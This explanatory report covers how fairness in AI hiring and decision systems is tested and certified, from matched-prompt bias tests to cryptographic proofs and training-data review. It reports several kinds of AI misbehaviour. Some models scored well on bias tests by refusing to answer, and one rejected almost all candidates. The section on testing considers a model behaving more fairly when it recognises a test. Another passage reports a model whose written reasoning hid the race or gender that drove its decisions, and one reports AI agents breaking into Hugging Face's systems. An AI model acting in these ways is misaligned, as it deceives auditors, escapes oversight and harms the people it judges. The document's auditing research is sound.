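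The certificates also depend on the detector, which agreed with human judgement in only 76% of cases. The interval accounts for random variation in which prefixes were sampled, but not for the detector's errors. Refusals also count as unbiased, and Chaudhary and colleagues found that several models got some of their good results by refusing to answer. Testing yes-or-no hiring decisions avoids detector errors, because a program can compare two decisions without interpreting text.

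In *Lumos* (2025), Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues later developed a programming language for writing such certificates. The certifier describes the distribution of prompts as a short program that generates them. If vendors published these programs, a buyer could see exactly what a certificate covers and rerun the test with new prompts.

Many bias tests use a second language model as the judge, and that model can also be biased. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) proposes adding random noise to a judge's scores to limit the average effect of irrelevant changes to the text. The guarantee is narrower than the title suggests. It applies to one fixed batch of judgements, not to new material, and covers only the kind of change that the certifier chose and any others that have no greater effect.

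### Harmless rewording also changes answers

Different decisions on two matched prompts do not prove that the model reacted to the applicant's group. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave 919 medical exam questions about patients to the language model DeepSeek-R1. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, while paraphrasing one sentence instead changed 14.1%. An auditor who saw only the first figure might have reported serious gender bias, although most of the changes probably came from the model's sensitivity to any edit.

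They recommend comparing every matched-prompt result with a baseline of harmless paraphrases. The paraphrases must alter about as much text as the edit that signals group membership, because longer edits change more answers. In one of their tests, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of altered tokens rose from 5% to 60%.

Using paraphrasing as a baseline can overturn published findings. An earlier study reported that patients' gender and writing style affected the medical advice language models gave. When Yang and colleagues repeated it with two models and 100 patient descriptions, the effect was significantly larger than that of paraphrasing in only 5 of 120 tests. All five concerned exaggerated, emotional language, not gender.

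These null results do not certify that the models are free of bias. In the exam experiment, the excess over paraphrasing was 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −2.4 to 4.0 points if the two rates are treated as independent, so a modest gender effect remains possible. In another test, on 70 decisions such as whether to approve a loan, the raw effect of race reached one unit of log-odds in one model, enough to raise a 50% chance of approval to 73%. This effect was not significant against the baseline, but with so few decisions, that is weak evidence of fairness.

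Flip rates also ignore the direction of a change. Suppose paraphrasing changes 55 of the screening tool's 1,000 decisions too, 28 in one direction and 27 in the other. The two flip rates are identical, but changing the applicant's group still leaves group B with 25 fewer interviews. Bias against a group shows up in the gap between selection rates, where random changes tend to cancel out, so a certificate should set its tolerance on that gap. It should also report the flip rates for both kinds of edit separately, because a tool that changes 5.5% of its decisions after a paraphrase treats individuals arbitrarily, even if it is fair to groups.

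Yang and colleagues did find gender bias when they measured which way the answers shifted. They asked two models whether 4,472 short biographies described professors or nurses. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. This rarely changed the answer, because one answer usually had a much higher probability than the other. In the larger model, the answer changed only 0.7 percentage points more often than when the biography was paraphrased. The effect could matter more in hiring, where many applicants score close to the pass mark. But this measurement requires the probabilities behind the model's answers, which some commercial developers do not disclose. An auditor without them can ask the same question many times and count the answers.

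The way a test indicates group membership can also create a false result. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) inserted racial terms into simple templates, such as "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons", and asked older models whether each sentence was negative, neutral or positive. Most models misread harmless sentences about White people as negative more often than they did for the average group. Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that this reflects hostility to White people. American writers often mention a person's race only when the person is not White, so a phrase like "White cartoonist" is rare in the training text and may look odd to a model. They have not proved this explanation, but it is a good reason to indicate race as real applications do, through names or memberships.

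### Bias that simple tests miss

Matched prompts can also make a biased model look fair. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models on résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In simple tests, the differences in interview rates were close to zero, as earlier studies had found. When Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, differences of up to 12 percentage points appeared. With details about Meta, the difference for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11.

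The effects were hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they could answer only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, but came back when the models were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that last test, Karvonen and Marks replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with an older version because the newer one rejected almost everyone.

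All the gaps favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. An auditor who looked only for bias against Black people or women would have passed these models, which is why the vendor's tolerance applies in both directions.

Karvonen and Marks did not use a paraphrase baseline, but random sensitivity to wording is unlikely to explain their findings. They measured the gap in interview rates instead of the flip rate, and the gap had the same direction across all the models. Their tests left out parts of a real hiring process, including detailed job descriptions in most cases, so the gaps might be larger or smaller in practice. An employer should build the pairs from applications it has received and use its own job descriptions, instructions and pass mark. If any of these change, the old result may no longer apply.

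Reading the models' explanations did not help detect bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the indicated race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. A certificate should be based on a model's decisions, because a neutral explanation is poor evidence of a neutral decision.

Some signs of group membership, such as dialect, are harder to isolate than a name. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues found that language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than they did speakers of Standard American English, although the prompts never mentioned race. A test that changes only names would miss this. But rewriting a text in another dialect changes many words, so the auditor needs a baseline in which an equal amount of the text is rewritten within one dialect.

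Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, point out that tests with fixed answer choices cannot detect differences in the tone, assumptions or quality of free text. For example, a model might make identical decisions about male and female job applicants, but write feedback that gives rejected men detailed technical advice and rejected women mostly encouragement.

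Comparing free-text responses requires a judge. Demir and colleagues used a model, and found that it gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person. They therefore swap the group words in one of the two responses and score both under the same prompt. They also labelled about 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether the person's group should affect the answer, because giving people from different groups the same answer is sometimes wrong, as in medicine.

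An auditor can also search for prompts that reveal bias. The method in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) starts with realistic questions and repeatedly rewrites them to draw out more biased answers. People then check the worst cases. This is a good way to find faults before release, but the questions are not a random sample, so an auditor cannot use the share that produces biased answers to estimate how often ordinary users will encounter bias.

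### Teams of models

Some systems have several language models discuss a case before making a decision, which might remove bias because the models can correct each other's mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested this with 120 cases from real emergency-department records, changing only the patient's stated race. Each team consisted of five copies of one model. The copies first independently rated how urgently the patient needed care on a five-level scale. They then read each other's answers over two rounds, and a final step combined their views.

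The researchers tested five models, each under four rules for which copies could read which answers. In all 20 combinations, the team of copies rated the Black version of a patient as more urgent on average, by 0.02 to 0.07 of a level. A gap of 0.05 means that the team would assign the Black versions a net total of about five extra levels of urgency per 100 patients. Discussion widened the gap in 12 combinations, narrowed it in seven and left it unchanged in one. Copies of the same model tend to share a bias, so agreement among them does not remove it.

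The direction of the gaps is convincing, because the individual models also favoured the Black version in most of the cases where race changed their answer. Llama did so 99 times out of 110. However, the same 120 cases appear in every combination, so the 20 results are not independent. The prompts also stated the patient's race outright and had no paraphrase baseline, so an unusual label such as "White" could have caused part of the effect.

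Wang and colleagues conclude that tests of the individual models cannot certify the team. For race, those tests showed a gap in the same direction as the team's, so they would have given some warning, but they would not have predicted the size of the team's gap. The results for sex are less clear. The models showed no sex disparity when tested alone, but in one arrangement they began to favour men for medical imaging during the discussion. This finding rests on ten cases, all in the same direction, and the disparity had disappeared by the final decision. It would matter to someone who reads the discussion, but it would not make a certificate about the final decisions false.

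Removing every mention of race before the final step hardly changed the gaps, because the earlier answers already reflected the patient's race. An auditor therefore has to change the detail that indicates group membership at the start, run the whole system on each version and compare the final decisions. If recruiters make the final decision, they should also receive the matched applications, without knowing which ones are tests.

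### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses matched prompts to measure political bias. It gives a model pairs of requests from opposing political sides, and a second model grades whether the two answers show equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) applied this method to six models with thousands of prompts.

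Developers usually publish such results in a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic (2026) released one for Claude Mythos Preview in April. In October, it reported a newer score for political even-handedness for three other models in a post about the US midterm elections, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on an automated news site.

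| Model | Figure | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 94.5% (Claude Opus 4.6: 97.4%) | Political even-handedness, from paired requests |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 13.5% (Claude Opus 4.6: 4.0%) | Refusals in the political test |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | Correct answers to ambiguous questions in BBQ |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 99% | Political even-handedness |

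The refusal rate matters because a model that refused every political request would treat both sides equally. Mythos Preview refused more often than its predecessor, but its refusal rate was similar across political perspectives.

The even-handedness figure also depends on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 regraded 250 prompts that a Claude model had graded. The grades differed most for Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Reasonable people could define even-handedness to include or exclude such pairs, so a difference of a few points between models graded by different methods means little.

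The Stochastic Parrot did not find how many pairs the 99% figure was based on, who or what graded them, or a confidence interval. It ran its own test of 36 pairs on two of the three models, with a judge from outside Anthropic, and the models were even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. This test can't confirm the 99% figure because it used a different design and was too small. The 95% confidence interval extends down to about 81% for a score of 34 out of 36, and to 90% even for a perfect score.

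BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, measures how much a model relies on stereotypes. An ambiguous question might mention a grandfather and his grandson and ask which of them was bad with computers, without giving any evidence. The correct answer is that there is not enough information. A perfect score shows that the model avoids guessing from stereotypes in this format. But the benchmark's questions have been public since 2022, so developers may have trained on them, and answering them is very different from ranking résumés.

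Anthropic also tested Claude Sonnet 5, a later model, for political bias and on BBQ. Federal buyers who must ask vendors about ideological neutrality can use the political results. But an employer can learn very little from either measure about whether a hiring tool built on one of these models would treat two applicants alike. The employer needs to test its own system, and to repeat the test if the developer changes the model without changing its name.

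### Whether a model behaves differently when tested

A model might recognise a matched-prompt test and discriminate less than it would in actual use. Such tests are often easy to recognise because they use published templates, very short résumés and prominent warnings against discrimination. Karvonen and Marks found close to zero bias in artificial tests but did find bias in more realistic ones, which is consistent with this explanation.

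The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which the added details change how the model weighs the applicants. The realistic company description produced no measurable gap in the leading models when they reasoned before answering. If these models had been fair only because they recognised a test, the description should have produced a gap in them too. But Karvonen and Marks did not design the experiment to separate the two explanations, so it can't rule out test recognition.

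An auditor can investigate whether a model recognizes tests by running two sets of matched pairs. The first set uses an obviously artificial template. The second uses real applications, mixed into the employer's normal workload and sent at different times. If the gap within pairs is larger in the second set, the auditor should rely on that set, whatever the reason for the difference. If the gaps are similar, recognition is less of a concern, although a capable model might still identify both sets as tests.

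A mathematical proof covering every possible input would avoid this problem because it would not depend on how the model behaved during a test. Chaudhary and colleagues consider such proofs impractical for large language models. Existing methods need access to the model's internal numbers, which commercial developers keep secret, and become too slow and imprecise as models grow. These methods work better on smaller models, including some that score job or credit applications.

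## Mathematical proofs and cryptographic certificates

Testing a sample always leaves doubt about the untested applications, and a mathematical proof can remove that doubt. Cryptography addresses the separate doubt about whether the owner really uses the model that passed.

### Proving a rule fair for an assumed population

*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) presented FairSquare, an early tool for such proofs. The user supplies a probability distribution for the population, the decision rule as a logical formula, and a limit for the impact ratio. FairSquare then calculates how likely a random member of each group is to get the favourable decision.

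*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) adapts a small example from earlier work. An employer offers a job to any applicant who attended one of the five top-ranked colleges or has more than five years' experience. In the assumed population, college rank follows a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 for both men and women. Experience averages 15 years for men and 10 for women, with a standard deviation of 5.

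Two sets of people get an offer. The first is everyone from a top-five college, which is 2.3% of women. The second is everyone from another college who has more than five years' experience, which is 97.7% × 84.1%, or 82.2% of women. Together the two sets include 84.5% of women. The same calculation for men gives 97.8%, so the impact ratio is 0.86 and the rule meets the four-fifths standard. This result has no margin of error because it isn't based on a sample.

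Now suppose that the women who apply average eight years of experience instead of ten:

| | Men | Women (average 10 years) | Women (average 8 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-five college | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| More than five years' experience | 97.7% | 84.1% | 72.6% |
| Job offer | 97.8% | 84.5% | 73.2% |
| Impact ratio | | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Both calculations are exact and evaluate the same employer's rule, but the first proves that the rule passes and the second proves that it fails. The verdict changes when women's average experience drops below about 8.8 years. The original population is itself a rough approximation, since its bell curve gives about 2% of women negative years of experience.

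Most rules do not divide exactly into boxes. If an employer weighs experience against college rank, a slanted line separates acceptance from rejection. FairSquare fills the accepted region with more and more boxes, which gives a lower bound on the probability of an offer. It fills the rejected region in the same way to get an upper bound, and stops when the possible values of the impact ratio all lie on one side of the limit.

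Albarghouthi and colleagues tried this on small models that predicted whether a person had a high income, counting a model as fair if women's selection rate was more than 85% of men's. In the simplest population, every trait was independent of every other, and FairSquare either proved each model fair or reached no verdict. A decision tree that ignores sex had to be fair in this population, because no other trait varied with sex. When the population had correlations like those in the real data, FairSquare proved that three of the same decision trees were unfair.

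A signer who relies on such a proof must therefore state and defend the assumed population. That population is usually a distribution fitted to data on a sample of real applicants, so the assumption reintroduces the sampling error that the proof seemed to remove.

VeriFair, a tool by Bastani and colleagues, draws artificial people from an assumed population and runs the model on them until the chance of a wrong verdict is below a chosen limit, such as one in ten billion. Such a strict limit is practical because generating artificial people takes only computing time. In one test, VeriFair checked whether a neural network recognised drawings of dogs by people outside the United States nearly as often as drawings by Americans. The check took 28,000 computer-generated drawings and about ten minutes. VeriFair can run indefinitely if the true ratio between the two groups' rates is almost exactly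 at the fairness threshold, and in one such case it had not finished after 96 hours. The one-in-ten-billion figure applies only to the artificial population. If real applicants differ from it, the chance of a wrong verdict about them could be far higher.

### Checking every possible applicant

*On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a definition of fairness that does not depend on a population. Under this definition, a bank's system is fair if changing any possible applicant's protected traits never changes the decision, as long as inputs a regulator has allowed, such as salary, stay the same.

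Deciding whether a system meets this definition is provably co-NP-complete. One counterexample shows that a system is unfair, but a proof of fairness has to rule out every possible counterexample. Any logical formula with yes/no variables can be turned into a lending rule that approves everyone in group A, but approves people in group B only if their answers make the formula true. The rule is fair exactly when the formula is true for every combination of answers. A method that always certified fairness quickly could therefore also quickly check whether any such formula is always true, and no known method can do that.

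With 1,000 yes/no inputs, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible applicants, but Chockler and Halpern still expect certification to be manageable. A regulator can quickly check one applicant by trying each value of the protected traits, and can repeat this for a large sample of real applicants, the only ones who matter in practice. This is sensible, but it gives the regulator a statistical result instead of a proof. As with matched prompts, if no decision changed for any of 3,000 applicants, the upper limit on the rate of changed decisions would still be about 0.1%.

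### Similar people and changed populations

Individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar treatment, is also hard to prove, because the prover has to find the worst pair of applicants rather than compute an average. Bastani and colleagues suggest checking that the condition holds for a large enough share of random pairs. This is a weak test, since two random applicants are seldom similar and the condition barely restricts how dissimilar applicants are treated. Albarghouthi and colleagues consider only similar pairs. This is better, but a small share of those pairs may still get different decisions.

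The FairProof method certifies individual fairness one decision at a time. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) reports that FairProof takes about four minutes per decision for a neural network with only 130 parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

Other certificates cover populations that differ from the training data. In *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, Kang, Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit on a model's average error in any population that has equal base rates and is within a chosen distance of the training population. The distance is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with nothing in common. In the simpler version, only the proportions of different groups change. For example, more suitable women might apply, but suitable women would have the same range of qualifications as before. In the general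 version, the qualifications within each group can change too.

If the certificate limits the error rate to 3% for suitable and unsuitable people in every group, the groups' selection rates and error rates differ by at most three points. This guarantee works well for accurate models, but the screening tool rejects 55% of suitable applicants from group B, so its certificate would be useless because it would allow gaps of up to 55 points.

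The requirement of equal base rates is also a serious restriction, because Kang and colleagues cannot issue a certificate if no population within the chosen distance meets it. For two equally large groups with base rates of 50% and 20%, no certificate is possible at any distance below about 0.11. Even when a certificate exists, it covers only populations in which the groups are equally qualified on paper, and the employer's applicants may not be like that.

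### Proving fairness without revealing the model

Owners often refuse to show a commercial model to outsiders. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method by which someone can convince others that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret. For a fairness claim, it works roughly like this:

1. The owner commits to a model by handing over a short code computed from it. The code reveals nothing about the model, but the owner cannot swap the model later without detection.
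2. The owner and the auditor settle the test data, the measure and the tolerance.
3. The owner runs the committed model on the test data and produces a proof that the results are genuine and that the disparity is within the tolerance.
4. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the model.
5. When the owner later uses a model to judge applicants, they or the auditor can check that it is the committed one.

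An owner could have one model certified and then use another. To prevent this, *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a regulator sign the code of a model that passes a fairness test. An applicant's software would then accept a decision only from a model whose code was signed.

Secrecy does not reduce the amount of test data that a certificate needs. Segal and colleagues require at least this many people in each group:

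n = 2 / (t − g)² × ln(2GY / δ)

Here t is the tolerance, g the observed gap, G the number of groups, Y the number of possible decisions and δ the accepted risk of error. With the vendor's tolerance of five points, an observed gap of two points and a 5% risk, n is about 11,300. The same selection rates would pass the equivalence test with about 1,240 people per group. The formula requires a larger sample because it does not rely on the bell-curve approximation.

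### OATH and AudiFair

Franzese and colleagues designed OATH to check a model's fairness both at certification and in use. In the first phase, the owner proves that the committed model is fair on a dataset the owner chooses. In the second, each client receives a signed answer and sends the auditor a coded record of it, which reveals neither the question nor the answer. In the third, the owner proves that the answers were fair to the real clients, and the auditor checks a random sample of the answers against the committed model. An owner who passed the first phase by choosing an unrepresentative dataset should therefore fail the third.

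This protection holds only if the owner, the auditor and the clients do not collude, and the clients are real people who give true information. OATH also needs each client's protected trait, which is a problem in hiring, where many applicants do not report their race. The guarantee covers the "vast majority" of answers, so a few could come from another model without detection. The published version also sets a separate pass mark for each group, which an American employer could hardly use without risking a claim of disparate treatment.

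*AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) completes the certification before release, so it doesn't need real clients. The test data come from an open procedure, based partly on random numbers, that is meant to prevent either side from manipulating them. AudiFair suits a buyer who wants evidence before any applicant is at risk. However, the result is less relevant if the test data are unrealistic, whereas OATH eventually tests the model on the people it has judged.

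The running times are hard to compare directly. OATH adds about 0.23 seconds to each client's request, and the later audit of a network with 42.5 million parameters averages 9.7 seconds per request. For 10,000 test records and a model of 100 small decision trees, AudiFair takes 42 seconds to produce a proof and two seconds to check it. A lender with a model of that kind could easily run AudiFair.

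### How large a model these methods can handle

Running a model inside a zero-knowledge proof is slow, so in *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) avoid running it on test data. They instead calculate an upper limit on the disparity from the model's parameters and a few facts about the population, such as how much the groups' averages differ on each input. They point out that the calculation needs some facts of this kind, because only a trivial model, such as one that accepts everybody, is fair for every possible input.

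The limit applies to the gap between the groups' average scores, which can be much smaller than the gap in selection rates. If everyone in group A scores 71 and everyone in group B scores 69, the averages are only two points apart, but a pass mark of 70 selects all of group A and none of group B. An employer who uses a pass mark would still need to test the selection rates.

| Method | Largest model in the examples above or in published tests | Time |
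|---|---|---|
| FairSquare | Decision tree with 44 conditions | 73 seconds |
| VeriFair | 16 million parameters, including the artificial population | About 10 minutes |
| FairProof | 130 parameters | About 4 minutes per decision |
| OATH | 42.5 million parameters | 9.7 seconds per request, in the later audit |
| FairZK | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |

FairSquare timed out on a neural network with three inputs and two hidden units when the traits were correlated, so its limit is lower than it may appear from the table.

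The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, thousands of times as many as any model in the table. Zhang and colleagues cite a method that can prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters produced a particular output, but each proof takes 15 minutes. The vendor's equivalence test needs about 2,880 applications even if the tool has no gap, so proving all the outputs would take about 30 days. That could be acceptable for a yearly certificate, but 15 minutes per proof is too slow for checking every decision while the applicant waits. Faster proofs would help OATH, because it can use any method that proves a model's outputs.

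VeriFair's approach could work for larger models because it only has to run them. But someone would have to supply a realistic population of artificial applications, and the result would be much like the statistical certificates for matched prompts.

### Owners who may not be honest

The owner of an unfair model can sometimes pass a black-box audit, because the auditor sees only the answers the owner provides. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an auditor can prevent this by knowing what plausible answers look like. It proves that public knowledge, such as a well-known dataset, does not reliably protect the audit, because the owner has it too.

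A private dataset offers some protection against an owner who alters a model's answers to look fair. The auditor collects cases with known correct answers, keeps them secret and counts the mistakes in the owner's answers. Altering answers usually adds mistakes, so large deceptions are easier to detect than small ones. The auditor has to decide how many mistakes are suspicious. With a strict limit, the auditor may accuse an honest owner whose model is merely inaccurate, while a loose limit leaves more room for deception. In hiring, such a dataset would be hard to build because nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed.

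Deeper access is another remedy. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) compared auditors who saw only a model's decisions with auditors who also saw its raw scores, or both its raw scores and its internal calculations. The auditors were neural networks that examined about 3,000 small models. More queries and computing power improved estimates of a gap between two groups more than deeper access did. Access was decisive, however, for detecting whether a developer had reported the model's real answer, and the earliest internal calculations helped most. The exact trade-offs may not apply to commercial systems, but the general pattern makes sense. Selection rates depend only on decisions, so an auditor who trusts the vendor can measure them without looking inside the model.

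An auditor may also need to examine the model's inputs. Chockler and Halpern want banks to disclose every input and how they calculate it, because an input with a harmless name can carry information about sex. They call this "grey box" access, since the rest of the model can stay secret.

In practice, model owners negotiate how much outsiders may see. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could address only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. A certificate should therefore state what the auditor was allowed to examine as well as the findings.

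A cryptographic proof can establish that the tested model is the one in use, which neither a private dataset nor a single inspection can do. But the proof does not cover the recruiters' choices, which are part of the vendor's claim. A proof of a disparity also does not reveal its cause, which an auditor would normally look for first in the training data.

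## Reviewing the training data

A model learns from examples, so a disparity in its decisions often begins in its data. The screening tool's training data might consist of past employees' job applications, each paired with a label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict. The vendor says the tool predicts performance after one year, so the label might be a manager's rating from the first annual review. A reviewer can examine these records before anyone trains a model, and can find causes of bias that tests of the tool's decisions miss.

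### How to review a dataset

A review has five steps:

1. Trace the source. The reviewer finds out who collected the records, when and why, and what they left out. If the FTC is right about IntelliVision, this step would have exposed how few people its training images showed.
2. Count who is represented, by group, subgroup and label. A dataset with 5,000 women in it may contain only a dozen women over 40 with high ratings.
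3. Compare the counts with the population that the system will serve. For the vendor, that means everyone who applies for the customer-service jobs, whereas the records cover only people whom the employer hired.
4. Check how people made the labels and whether the labels are wrong more often for one group. The reviewer can ask other raters to judge a random sample from each group again, without showing them the first rating or the person's group.
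5. Look for past decisions that the model would copy. The pymetrics models, for example, learned from clients' current employees, so their labels reflected earlier hiring choices.

Checking the labels takes the most work, but without it an error-rate test can be worthless. Suppose that 200 of 500 past employees in each group did the job well, and that managers gave good ratings to all 200 in group A but only 150 of the 200 in group B. A model that reproduced these ratings perfectly would appear to make no errors in either group, because the auditor would be comparing its predictions with the same ratings. Yet it would reject a quarter of the good workers in group B. A test of selection rates would show a gap of ten points, but the vendor could cite the ratings to argue that group A performed better.

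### A statistical check on a dataset

A chi-squared test compares the counts in a dataset with the counts that the reviewer expected. Yik, Serafini and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Bias in Data Using Two-Distribution Hypothesis Tests*, examined UCI Adult, a public dataset for training models to predict whether an American adult earns more than $50,000 a year. They asked whether the process that produced the men's labels could also have produced the women's. Of the men, 30.4% were in the higher bracket, so the expectation was that 30.4% of the 16,192 women would be too. Yik and colleagues used a test of their own design, but a chi-squared test on their figures is easier to follow:

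| | $50,000 or less | More than $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the dataset | 14,423 | 1,769 |
| Women expected at the men's rates | 11,270 | 4,922 |
| Difference | 3,153 | −3,153 |
| Difference squared, divided by the expected count | 882 | 2,020 |

The last row adds up to about 2,900. With two categories, chance alone would produce a total above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so chance can't explain the difference. This calculation treats the men's percentages as exact, but allowing for their sampling error still gives a total of about 2,250.

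The labels may record the women's incomes accurately even if the data fails the test. Yik and colleagues attribute the difference to many societal factors, and they treat a failed test as a reason to stop and investigate before training.

The result also depends on what distribution the reviewer expects. Yik and colleagues tested the risk ratings that COMPAS gave Black defendants. Fewer were "low" than expected based on white defendants' ratings, but more were "low" than expected from an equal split between "low", "medium" and "high", which a careless reader might mistake for favouritism. A reviewer should therefore write down and justify the expected distribution before counting. As with any significance test, a pass is weak evidence when the dataset is small.

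Reviewing the training data can help the developer find what to fix, whereas a gap in selection rates shows only that there may be a problem. Yik and colleagues argue that checking the data before training is the most logical approach because the dataset is the root of the problem. That isn't always true, since pass marks and recruiters can also cause disparities.

### The health-care algorithm

The health-care algorithm that Ragnedda and Ruiu cite is the best-known example of a bad label. US health systems used it to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared its scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified the top-scoring 3% of patients for its programme and asked doctors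 to consider others with above-average scores.

The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted patients' medical costs well, as its developer had trained it to do. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, for example, Black patients averaged $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An auditor who checked calibration against cost would have passed the algorithm.

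However, the programme was meant for patients with the greatest medical needs. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. A count of diagnosed conditions alone could have understated the difference, because a diagnosis requires access to a doctor.

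The cause was the label, which was the cost of care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how much care these patients need.

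Black patients made up about 12% of the records and 17.7% of the patients above the automatic cut-off. By these figures, the algorithm selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients, so a test of selection rates would have missed the problem and made the algorithm appear to favour Black patients.

To estimate the size of the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu present the increase as the result of predicting something closer to need, but it came from swapping patients, not from a new label. When the researchers trained new models on different labels, the change was smaller, though still large:

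| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

None of these models used race either. Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share. The model became better at finding sick patients but worse at finding those with high costs.

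The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the label to one that combined health with cost, while keeping the same inputs and training process, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors who reviewed the scores did little to correct them. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from each score band, a difference that chance could explain. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the figure to 26.9%. An employer's recruiters may also fail to notice a bad label.

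Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the fault because the hospital had measures of health that did not depend on cost. To check managers' ratings, the screening tool's vendor would likewise need another measure of performance. Customer satisfaction scores might help, but customers have prejudices too. If no independent measure exists, a certificate can describe how managers produced the ratings but can't state that the ratings are equally accurate for both groups.

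### Balanced data and biased models

If a review finds too few examples of one group, such as women, the developer may collect more of them or remove examples of other groups. This can help, but it doesn't guarantee an unbiased model.

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) tested this with two collections of photographs of people: COCO, used to train models to name the objects in a picture, and imSitu, used to train models to name the activity. The researchers removed pictures until each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and with women. They then trained another program to guess whether a picture showed a man or a woman from either the human labels alone or the model's output alone. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

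| Collection | Correct guesses from human labels | Correct guesses from model output |
|---|---|---|
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 76.9% |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 74.8% |
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 63.2% |

Balancing removed most of the information about gender from the labels but much less from the models' output. Wang and colleagues think the models relied on unlabelled things in the pictures. For example, children might often appear in cooking scenes and also appear more often with women than with men. A model could then treat a child as a sign of cooking and predict "cooking" too often for women, even if the cooking pictures showed equal numbers of men and women.

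The comparison between the two columns is not quite fair, because the guessing program saw the models' detailed scores but only yes-or-no human labels. Being able to guess someone's gender from a model's output is also not the same as harm to that person. But neither point explains why balancing imSitu made so little difference to the model trained on it. Balancing also shrank the training set by about 40% and made the model less accurate. These image models are old, but they are enough to show that balanced data don't guarantee an unbiased model.

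### Training on text from other models

Developers increasingly train language models on synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied what happens when a small language model learns repeatedly from its own writing. The model first trained on 27,752 human-written biographies, balanced across 28 professions, then spent five rounds writing new biographies and training on them.

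One measure of bias combined the differences in how often the model identified men's and women's professions correctly. It rose from 10.3 to 13.2 after training on the balanced human text. When the model wrote each new biography by continuing the opening of a real one, the measure reached 19.4 after five rounds. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the measure peaked at 18.8, then fell to 13.5.

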